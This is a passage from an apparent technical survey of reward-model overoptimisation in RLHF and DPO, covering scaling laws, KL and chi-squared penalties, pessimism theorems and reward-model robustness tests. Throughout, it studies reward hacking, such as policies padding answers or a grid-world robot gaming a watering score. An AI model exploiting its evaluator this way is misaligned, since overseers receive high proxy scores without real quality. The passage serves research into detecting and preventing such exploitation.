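Gao et al. attribute most of the downward bend, and so most of b, to extremal Goodhart. On this account, b is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust on unfamiliar outputs. In related experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, the kind of error this account predicts.

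This evidence is indirect because Gao and colleagues measured distance from the reference policy, not how unusual each output was for the reward model or how wrong its score was. Distance is related to unusualness, since the reference policy generated the training pairs. But under best-of-n, every candidate comes from that policy, so "outside the training data" can only mean the rare, high-scoring answers that 90,000 comparisons barely cover. The relabelling experiments in the previous section give the interpretation some independent support, because labels on current outputs helped more than the same number of old labels.

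### The KL penalty as early stopping

A KL penalty is the standard defence against this kind of failure, so Gao and colleagues varied its strength, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and reward model throughout. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy. At any given divergence, though, the gold score was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty in effect acted as early stopping.

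The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A run with the penalty could score higher on the proxy without being any better, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

Early stopping is still useful because ending training at the peak gold score avoids the later decline, but finding that peak requires gold scores. If the scores come from human labellers, this means either evaluating the policy at several points during training or fitting the scaling law to a few early points and extrapolating.

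Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's own limit on each update indirectly slows the drift from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues don't know why.

Different settings did give a less favourable result. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they reversed 25% of the labels. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this significantly reduced the final gold score. (Conservative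 combinations of several reward models needed only 0.01.)

If the KL penalty acted only as early stopping, some coefficient should have held the policy at its peak. The right value may lie between those that Coste and colleagues tried, or noisy labels may change the relationship. Either way, engineers can't assume that a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline will preserve the gains. For some distributions of reward error, a KL penalty provably fails altogether.

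### The predicted gain from retraining

The reinforcement learning law also gives a prediction for repeated retraining of the reward model. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh reward model every time. One round then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

This exceeds the gain from a single long round by b·d·log k. The part of the score that depends on the coefficient a doesn't change, so retraining should not help with ordinary noise in the reward model.

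The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The second assumption has some empirical basis. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, its square root grows in proportion to the number of steps, so two rounds of equal length cover twice the distance of one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds because their law can't hold over very short distances.

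The formula also overestimates the gain from repeated rounds. If every round stops at its own peak, the formula gives k rounds k times the gain of one. With the invented coefficients, ten rounds would put the average answer 11 standard deviations above the reference policy's, which is hardly credible because good answers would run out well before then.

Wolf and colleagues came closest to testing the formula, although they did not fit it to their four rounds. At a fixed total distance, the formula predicts that the third retraining, which starts the fourth round, should add about 40% as much as the first, but most of their methods had levelled off by then. The formula also assumes continued training of one policy, an approach that failed in these runs. The method that worked best restarted the policy, so the distances did not add up as the formula assumes, and pooled data, so the coefficients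 did not stay constant. However, the formula describes short rounds, and theirs were long enough for the first policy to overoptimise severely. None of these experiments tested many short rounds.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some popular methods train the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods still overoptimise in much the same way as those that use a reward model.

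The best known of these methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the exact solution of the penalised objective, which weights each answer's reference probability by e^(r/τ). Solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = τ·log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The usual loss for training a reward model therefore becomes a loss for training the policy, which also acts as an implicit reward model. Two related methods keep this structure but replace the logistic loss: IPO uses a quadratic loss and SLiC uses a hinge loss.

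Rafailov and colleagues trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using each method with seven values of τ. Their gold score was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for all three methods, though IPO was the least affected. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then declined, so the decline was not overfitting from repeated examples.

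The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest held up best. Gao and colleagues reported that policy size had a weak effect, but here a larger policy also means a larger implicit reward model, and both studies found that larger reward models held up better.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but doesn't show which of the two formulas is better.

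DPO never scores a newly sampled answer during training, so its distribution shift must arise differently. The loss depends only on how the policy changes the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and both can fall together. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must go to other answers, including some that no comparison covers. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and answer C appears in no comparison. If the reference policy gave all three equal probability, any policy that gives A and B equal probability fits this data perfectly, even if it puts nearly all of its probability on C.

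Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using a single comparison between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data, and DPO distributed it differently from run to run. A related effect appeared in the language models. Their summaries improved as the probability of preferred answers fell somewhat, but got worse as it fell past a certain point.

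People often prefer longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this tendency. A length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the penalty may have made this overoptimisation worse. Smaller models relied on length much more than larger ones.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that held-out accuracy did not help in choosing a policy. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of summaries had no discernible relation to the win rate. This is less hopeful than the weak link that Gao and colleagues saw between validation loss and robustness. But Gao and colleagues compared different reward models under the same amount of best-of-n sampling, while Rafailov and colleagues compared policies that had undergone different amounts of optimisation, which accuracy on a fixed set of pairs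 does not capture.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found a clean trend for the size of the reward model but not for the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a trend for data. They argue that the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and that the KL budget should grow with log M.

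Their theory reduces the problem to picking a winner from a large pool. The gold scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy may use the M comparisons in any way it likes, but it can move at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores quality. Its expected gain over the reference policy then satisfies

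gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits, one from divergence and one from data. For the divergence limit, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this expression and gives σ√(2K). Intuitively, a divergence of K nats is enough to pick the best of about e^K answers, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. For the data limit, M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other answers to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM.

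For large M and K, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the bound. If labellers compare every pair in a set of √(2M) answers, they obtain a complete ranking, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked relevant answer that its budget allows. The factor is √2 because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. Noisy labels weaken the guarantee at small M but do not change its form.

The gold score never falls in this theory because the proxy is a posterior mean, meaning each answer's expected gold score given all the comparisons. For any policy that relies on the comparisons, the expected proxy score equals the expected gold score, so raising one cannot lower the other. Once the data limit is reached, further divergence neither raises nor lowers the gold score. Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but that risk comes from errors in trained reward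 models, which the theorem leaves out.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. Because they chose n by the gold score, the results show what perfect early stopping would achieve.

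With noise-free labels and the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the two larger proxies, the line in √(log M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The fit extends down to 600 comparisons, so there is little sign of the 2,000-comparison threshold that Gao and colleagues saw with much older models.

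The exact form is less certain, because a straight line in log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is nearly linear in log M, so the two forms are hard to tell apart. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies. With labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. It is safer to conclude only that gains grow very slowly with data. If the square-root form holds exactly, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by less than 3%.

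Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger datasets always covered more prompts, and even the smallest covered two. The results therefore do not show what happens when labellers judge more answers to the same prompts.

The advice to set the budget near log M is hard to apply. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 800,000 samples. The policy that nearly attains the bound needs only log √(2M), or 6.7 nats, which takes about 2,100 samples. Both figures assume p = 1. A smaller p lowers them, but nobody knows p for a real dataset. In theory, the gains from the two budgets are within a factor of √2 of each other, but with a trained reward model the larger budget could lie far beyond the peak. The experiment doesn't show whether it does, because it stopped at 8 nats and the fits describe the height of the peak, not its location.

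Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy either. To imitate reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, and the fits were almost unchanged. But reweighting can only choose among answers already sampled from the reference policy, and it can't diverge from that policy by more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats. PPO can diverge by hundreds of nats and reach answers that no such sample would contain. It also needs much more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a limit of 9 nats might stop it long before its peak.

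## What can be proved about optimising an imperfect score

Scaling laws describe the reward models that researchers have trained, whereas a theorem covers every evaluator that meets its assumptions. Because a theorem must hold even for the worst of these evaluators, its guarantees are often much weaker than typical results. Most of the theorems below assume an evaluator that is fairly accurate on the reference policy's outputs, and show how far a policy can move from the reference before that accuracy stops being useful.

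### Low average error and coverage

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good result from optimisation, as in the first section's 1% example. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on outputs from the reference policy. Suppose that true quality runs from 0 to 1, and the evaluator's only mistake is to give a score of 1 to a set of worthless answers, which make up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Then ε² is only 0.0001, but a policy that always answers from this set scores 1 and has a true quality of 0.

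A policy's exposure to such errors depends on its coverage by the reference policy:

C(π) = average, over outputs of π, of π(output) / π_ref(output)

The value is 1 when the two policies are identical, and it rises as π concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. A high value therefore means poor coverage. The bad policy above has a coverage of 10,000. If a policy produces anything that the reference policy never does, its coverage is infinite.

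Coverage and ε² together limit how wrong the evaluator can be, on average, about a policy:

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × ε²)

The bound follows from writing the average under π as an average under the reference policy, with each output weighted by the probability ratio, and then applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the example, both sides of the bound equal 1, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

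Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected true reward falls short of that of some good comparison policy π*. If π̂ maximises the proxy score, then

regret of π̂ ≤ √(C(π*) × ε²) + √(C(π̂) × ε²)

because π* can only be better than π̂ if the evaluator underrates π*, overrates π̂, or both. The second term causes the trouble. Optimisation picks π̂ for its proxy score, and nothing stops it from picking a badly covered policy.

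No algorithm can remove the first term. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on regret for any method that chooses an answer from the proxy score. For every such method and every attainable coverage value C of at least 16, there is a true reward, a proxy with error ε² and a comparison policy with coverage at most C for which the regret is at least ¼√(C × ε²). Intuitively, the same proxy is compatible with several true rewards, and a method that uses only the proxy can't do well on all of them. The bound describes the worst case, so regret with a real reward model may be much lower.

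Coverage grows very fast with KL divergence, because it is always at least e^KL. A policy 10 nats from the reference policy has a coverage of at least 22,000, and the summarisation policy, at 250 nats, had a coverage above 10^108. At such distances, the bound is uninformative for any realistic ε². When reinforcement learning moves a policy tens of nats and still improves true quality, the evaluator's errors must be less harmful than the worst case the bound allows.

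### Heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score U as the true value V plus an error X, and studies how the result of optimising U depends on extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not.

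Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value must approach the reference policy's as the divergence shrinks. Such a policy can therefore have a very high proxy score with almost no gain in true value, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

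The proof constructs the policy by picking a high threshold t, raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, and leaving everything else in proportion. These outputs add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of 1/P(U > t). With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

The table works this out for scores with P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10.

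| Threshold t | Frequency above t, reference policy | Frequency above t, new policy | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.02, and a gain of 15 would take more than 112 nats.

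The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. No training run would find by chance an output that has a probability of 1 in 10^18 under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the proxy score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which would allow true gains. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy can then raise its proxy score most efficiently by making rare errors more extreme.

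Light-tailed errors are much safer if they are also independent of true value. Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the optimal policy's weights e^(U/τ) factor into e^(X/τ) × e^(V/τ), where X is the error and V is the true value. If X and V are independent, the first factor affects only the distribution of errors, so true value has the same distribution as if V itself had been the reward. Weakening the penalty then raises expected true value without limit, provided that V has no upper bound and the tails are thin enough for the optimal policy to exist at every τ.

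This result depends largely on the error being independent of the true value, V. In the 1% example, no error exceeds 2, but quality collapses because every error falls on a worthless answer. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler case, in which V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value tends to 0. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because even among mediocre outputs the better ones need a smaller error to reach the same score. Both limits are far below the unlimited gain that independence would allow.

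### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

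Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so the paper also used a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.026. In catastrophic Goodhart, by contrast, a small divergence produces a large rise in score.

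These measurements are of scores rather than errors, but light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, since heavy tails in the error and the true value would otherwise have to cancel. The search also covered only a minute fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Still, the result suggests that heavy tails are not the usual reason reward models fail. The overoptimisation in the scaling experiments still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence between error and true value, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

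### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) drops the assumptions about tails and independence and requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. It defines reward hacking as occurring when an optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than overoptimisation, since a policy whose true reward has passed its peak may still be better than the one it started from.

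Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which is simply coverage minus 1. Measure both gains over the reference policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then, for any policy that does nothing the reference policy never does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proof subtracts r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy, which leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. This remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

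For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and true reward, the guaranteed true gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations at n = 5 and disappears beyond n = 21. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal, the actual gain would be 0.93 standard deviations at n = 5 and would keep rising. The guarantee is lower because correlation alone can't rule out concentrated errors, such as those of the evaluator in the 1% example, whose correlation with true quality is also 0.80.

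A chi-squared penalty can offer this protection because it grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. The policy in the last row of the heavy-tail table has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a χ² of about 100 million. The scores have a finite variance, so the correlation theorem can apply to them, and the theorem's chi-squared penalty would rule out this policy.

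The guarantee may also be too cautious to permit any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets the lower bound above zero. Maximising the bound would then safely leave the policy unchanged, but miss that improvement.

In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a large change in the situations an agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in such tasks. In their theorem, they instead use a penalty that compares how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of comparison are the same.

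They tested the penalties in five settings. Four used hand-written proxies: average car speed instead of commuting time, a pandemic-control score that ignored political downsides, an insulin-dosing score that favoured low cost over health, and a tomato-watering score in a small grid world, where a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato as watered. In the fifth, they trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

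| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
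| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | – |

Training without a penalty did very badly in every task. In the insulin task, most of the improvement came from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty on both reached −48.9, close to the −47.6 for χ². Using χ² mattered much more in the tomato world, where the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. For the language model, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the evidence that χ² is better for chatbots is weak.

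Two practical details weaken the link between theorem and experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, but an engineer wouldn't have the true reward to choose by. They also had to estimate the divergence over situations with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and this classifier is another learned evaluator that can be wrong.

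### Pessimism

A pessimistic method optimises a lower bound on the true reward instead of an estimate of it. Suppose one answer has an estimated score of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and another has 1.5, give or take 1.5. Ordinary optimisation picks the second. A pessimistic method compares the lower bounds, 0.9 and 0, and picks the first.

The general argument takes one line. Let L(π) be a valid lower bound on the true reward J(π) of every policy, and let π̂ maximise L. Then

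J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*)

and the regret is at most J(π*) − L(π*), the uncertainty about the comparison policy. Uncertainty about π̂ has dropped out, and with it the troublesome second term from the start of this section. The data need to cover one good policy, instead of every policy that optimisation might reach.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies this principle to preference learning. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to longer rankings. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood converges on the true reward, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version of the fitted reward succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition.

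The two findings are compatible because comparisons barely constrain the weight of a feature that rarely differs within a pair, as the first section explained. If the fitted weight is too high, maximising the fitted reward will push the policy towards that feature. The pessimistic version scores each policy using the least favourable of the weights that fit the data reasonably well, so a feature whose weight is poorly constrained can't make a policy look good. This reasoning relies on the linear form. In a deep network, the features change during training and the set of plausible reward functions is much harder to describe.

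Huang and colleagues start later in the process, with a finished reward model and a single prompt. They first show what best-of-n can achieve. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants,

regret ≤ C(π*) × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term reflects the chance that n samples contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's answers. The second comes from coverage, which is at most n because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before. Raising n therefore shrinks the first term but increases the second.

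Ignoring the logarithm, the best compromise is n = (C/ε)^(2/3), with a regret of about (C × ε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives 100 samples and a regret of about 0.10, compared with an unavoidable minimum of about 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n closes this gap in the worst case. The gap closes if the maximum probability ratio between π* and the reference policy is small, not just the average.

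Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, sets the degree of caution separately from the amount of computation. It gives each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. β sets the degree of caution, and the algorithm uses a batch of sampled answers to find the λ that makes the average weight 1. It then considers sampled answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The positive weights rise linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty would make them rise exponentially, so a few overrated answers are less likely to get most of the weight.

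This weighting is the exact solution for a chi-squared penalty. The evaluator's average error under π is at most √(C(π) × ε²), which never exceeds β × C(π) + ε²/(4β). Subtracting the penalty, β × C(π), from the proxy score therefore gives a lower bound on true reward, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. With β = ε/√C(π*), the regret matches the unavoidable minimum up to a constant factor. Drawing more samples can't push performance below the guarantee, but it can still reduce performance that started above it.

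In experiments on mathematics and chemistry questions, the pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-n depended on the reward model. With the small model Phi-3-Mini as the policy and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but held n at 8,192.

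They suspect that right-or-wrong marking hid part of the advantage. On such questions, the ideal policy picks evenly among the correct answers the reference policy would give, so the ratio of its probability to the reference policy's is the same for each of them. The average and maximum ratios are therefore equal, and in that case a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

### Which assumptions can engineers check?

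Engineers can estimate average error and correlation on the reference policy by labelling a random sample of its outputs, but the sample can miss rare outputs that the evaluator scores wrongly. Suppose that 10,000 labelled outputs reveal no errors. At 95% confidence, the evaluator could still be completely wrong about 3 outputs in 10,000, which would make ε² equal to 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage bound then guarantees an average error below 0.1 only for policies with a coverage of 33 or less. Best-of-n reaches that limit at n = 66, and every policy more than 3.5 nats from the reference policy exceeds it.

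Real labels are also noisier than this, and pairwise comparisons don't provide the true score needed to calculate a squared error. Estimates of r are just as likely to miss rare errors.

Engineers can in principle measure the coverage of the optimised policy, since they can compute both policies' probabilities for any output. In practice, a few enormous probability ratios may dominate the average. Best-of-n doesn't require this measurement because its coverage is at most n. The coverage of a good comparison policy is harder to measure because nobody knows which policy that is. The recommended β is therefore also unknown, and choosing it by trial requires gold scores, as early stopping does.

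Sampling can't establish that errors are light-tailed, but engineers can make them so by capping the score. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping has a drawback where true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent that would stop accounting for very large gains and losses. Capping also doesn't address dependence between error and quality. Labelled outputs can reveal that dependence, and the scaling experiments suggest it is common.

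Pessimism requires an estimate of where the evaluator is likely to be wrong, which a single reward model doesn't provide. A common substitute is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, but this helps only if their scores differ on the outputs that some of them overrate.

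## Reward models tested on unfamiliar languages, prompts and text

Pessimistic methods rely on estimates of where an evaluator is likely to be wrong. The easiest way to find out is to give the evaluator labelled pairs of an unfamiliar kind and count its mistakes. The pairs don't change in response to its scores, so one labelled set can test any number of reward models. But such a test measures average error on a sample that someone chose, whereas optimisation favours the outputs that the evaluator overrates most.

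### Translated and scrambled summaries

Prompts and responses usually change together, but LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the two changes in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, which had been part of its training data. In each comparison, the prompt is a post and the two responses are summaries of it. They used a translation program to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, German or Spanish, and kept the original human labels.

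LeVine and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration. The reward model's confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. A reward model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure departures from this, they sorted the test pairs into ten bins by confidence and calculated

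calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the posts. Accuracy on translated summaries was similar across the three languages, ranging from 65.2% for German to 66.4% for Spanish. Some of the drop may come from mistakes by the translation program, which could change which summary is better.

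The calibration errors suggest that the reward model's average confidence fell by only about one point on translated summaries, while its accuracy fell by nearly seven. This estimate assumes that the model was overconfident in every bin, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The sum is about 87% for English summaries and 86% for translated ones.

A reward model's overconfidence matters under a KL penalty, but not for best-of-n sampling. Engineers can raise the penalty strength τ to correct for a model that exaggerates all the gaps between its scores by the same factor, but this doesn't work if the model exaggerates them only for unfamiliar answers.

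LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, at rates from zero upwards. As they scrambled more of the summaries' words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence. Confidence then fell enough to catch up, so the calibration error was lower on badly scrambled summaries than on intact ones. A low calibration error does not make a reward model useful, because a model that gives every pair 50% and is right half the time has an error of zero. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the human label may no longer hold for a badly scrambled pair.

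The reward model handled the translated text much as it handled text with about 15% of its words altered, a level at which confidence falls less than accuracy. Its confidence was therefore most misleading on mildly unfamiliar responses, which a policy in training probably reaches before very strange ones.

Even when the posts were entirely random words, the reward model's accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without seeing the original post, so the model was probably scoring summaries largely on their own features, such as fluency. A policy could then raise its score without writing more faithful summaries.

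### Can the scores reveal unfamiliar text?

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the shift from the scores alone, which would help anyone who can query a reward model but not inspect it. They borrowed the energy score from image classification. For two responses with scores r₀ and r₁, it is

energy = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁))

A high energy marks the pair as unfamiliar. The reasoning is that a classifier's outputs are higher for inputs that resemble its training examples, so low outputs suggest an unfamiliar input.

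The method worked moderately well. It assigned higher energy to a pair with translated summaries than to an original pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The rate was 63% when only the posts were translated and 77% when both posts and summaries were.

The energy score has a serious flaw as a defence against overoptimisation, though. Energy falls as the reward model's score rises, so a badly overrated answer looks especially familiar. In the worked example of the first section, the unfamiliar outputs score 2 and the familiar ones at most 1, so the energy score would rank the unfamiliar outputs as more familiar. It can flag unfamiliar text that the reward model scores low, but optimisation produces little text of that kind.

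### Explicit and implicit reward models

In theory, the implicit reward model inside a policy trained by DPO can represent the same preferences as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the two generalise equally well.

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three collections of comparisons, including the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. Each was tested on held-out pairs from its own training collection and on five other collections, which differed in both prompts and responses.

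On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the experiments, so held-out accuracy gave no reason to choose between them. On the other collections, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the same prompts but tested on answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, labelled by GPT-4. The implicit reward model did worse in both cases. The cause isn't settled, but one conjecture is that DPO has to learn to write preferred answers, which is harder than learning to recognise them.

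The difference also affected a trained policy. In iterative DPO, a reward model labels new answers from the current policy, which then trains on those labels. Lin and colleagues began with a 2-billion-parameter policy that had already had one round of ordinary DPO. They tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a stronger model, here GPT-4. The policy's win rate, corrected for answer length, was 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. This is only one small policy, but the direction agrees with the accuracy tests.

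### Translation metrics outside their usual domains

Machine translation researchers have relied on learned evaluators for years. A metric such as COMET starts from a pretrained language model and is trained on human ratings of translations, mostly from the annual WMT competitions. Those competitions often use the same domains each year, such as news, so a metric can do well in each new one without being tested on unfamiliar kinds of text. The organisers had described such metrics as robust to different domains.

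In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested translation metrics on abstracts of biomedical papers. Linguists with medical experience gave about 25,000 ratings to translations by 21 systems in 11 language directions. The researchers measured each metric's agreement with these ratings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of translation pairs that the metric and the raters ranked in the same order, minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

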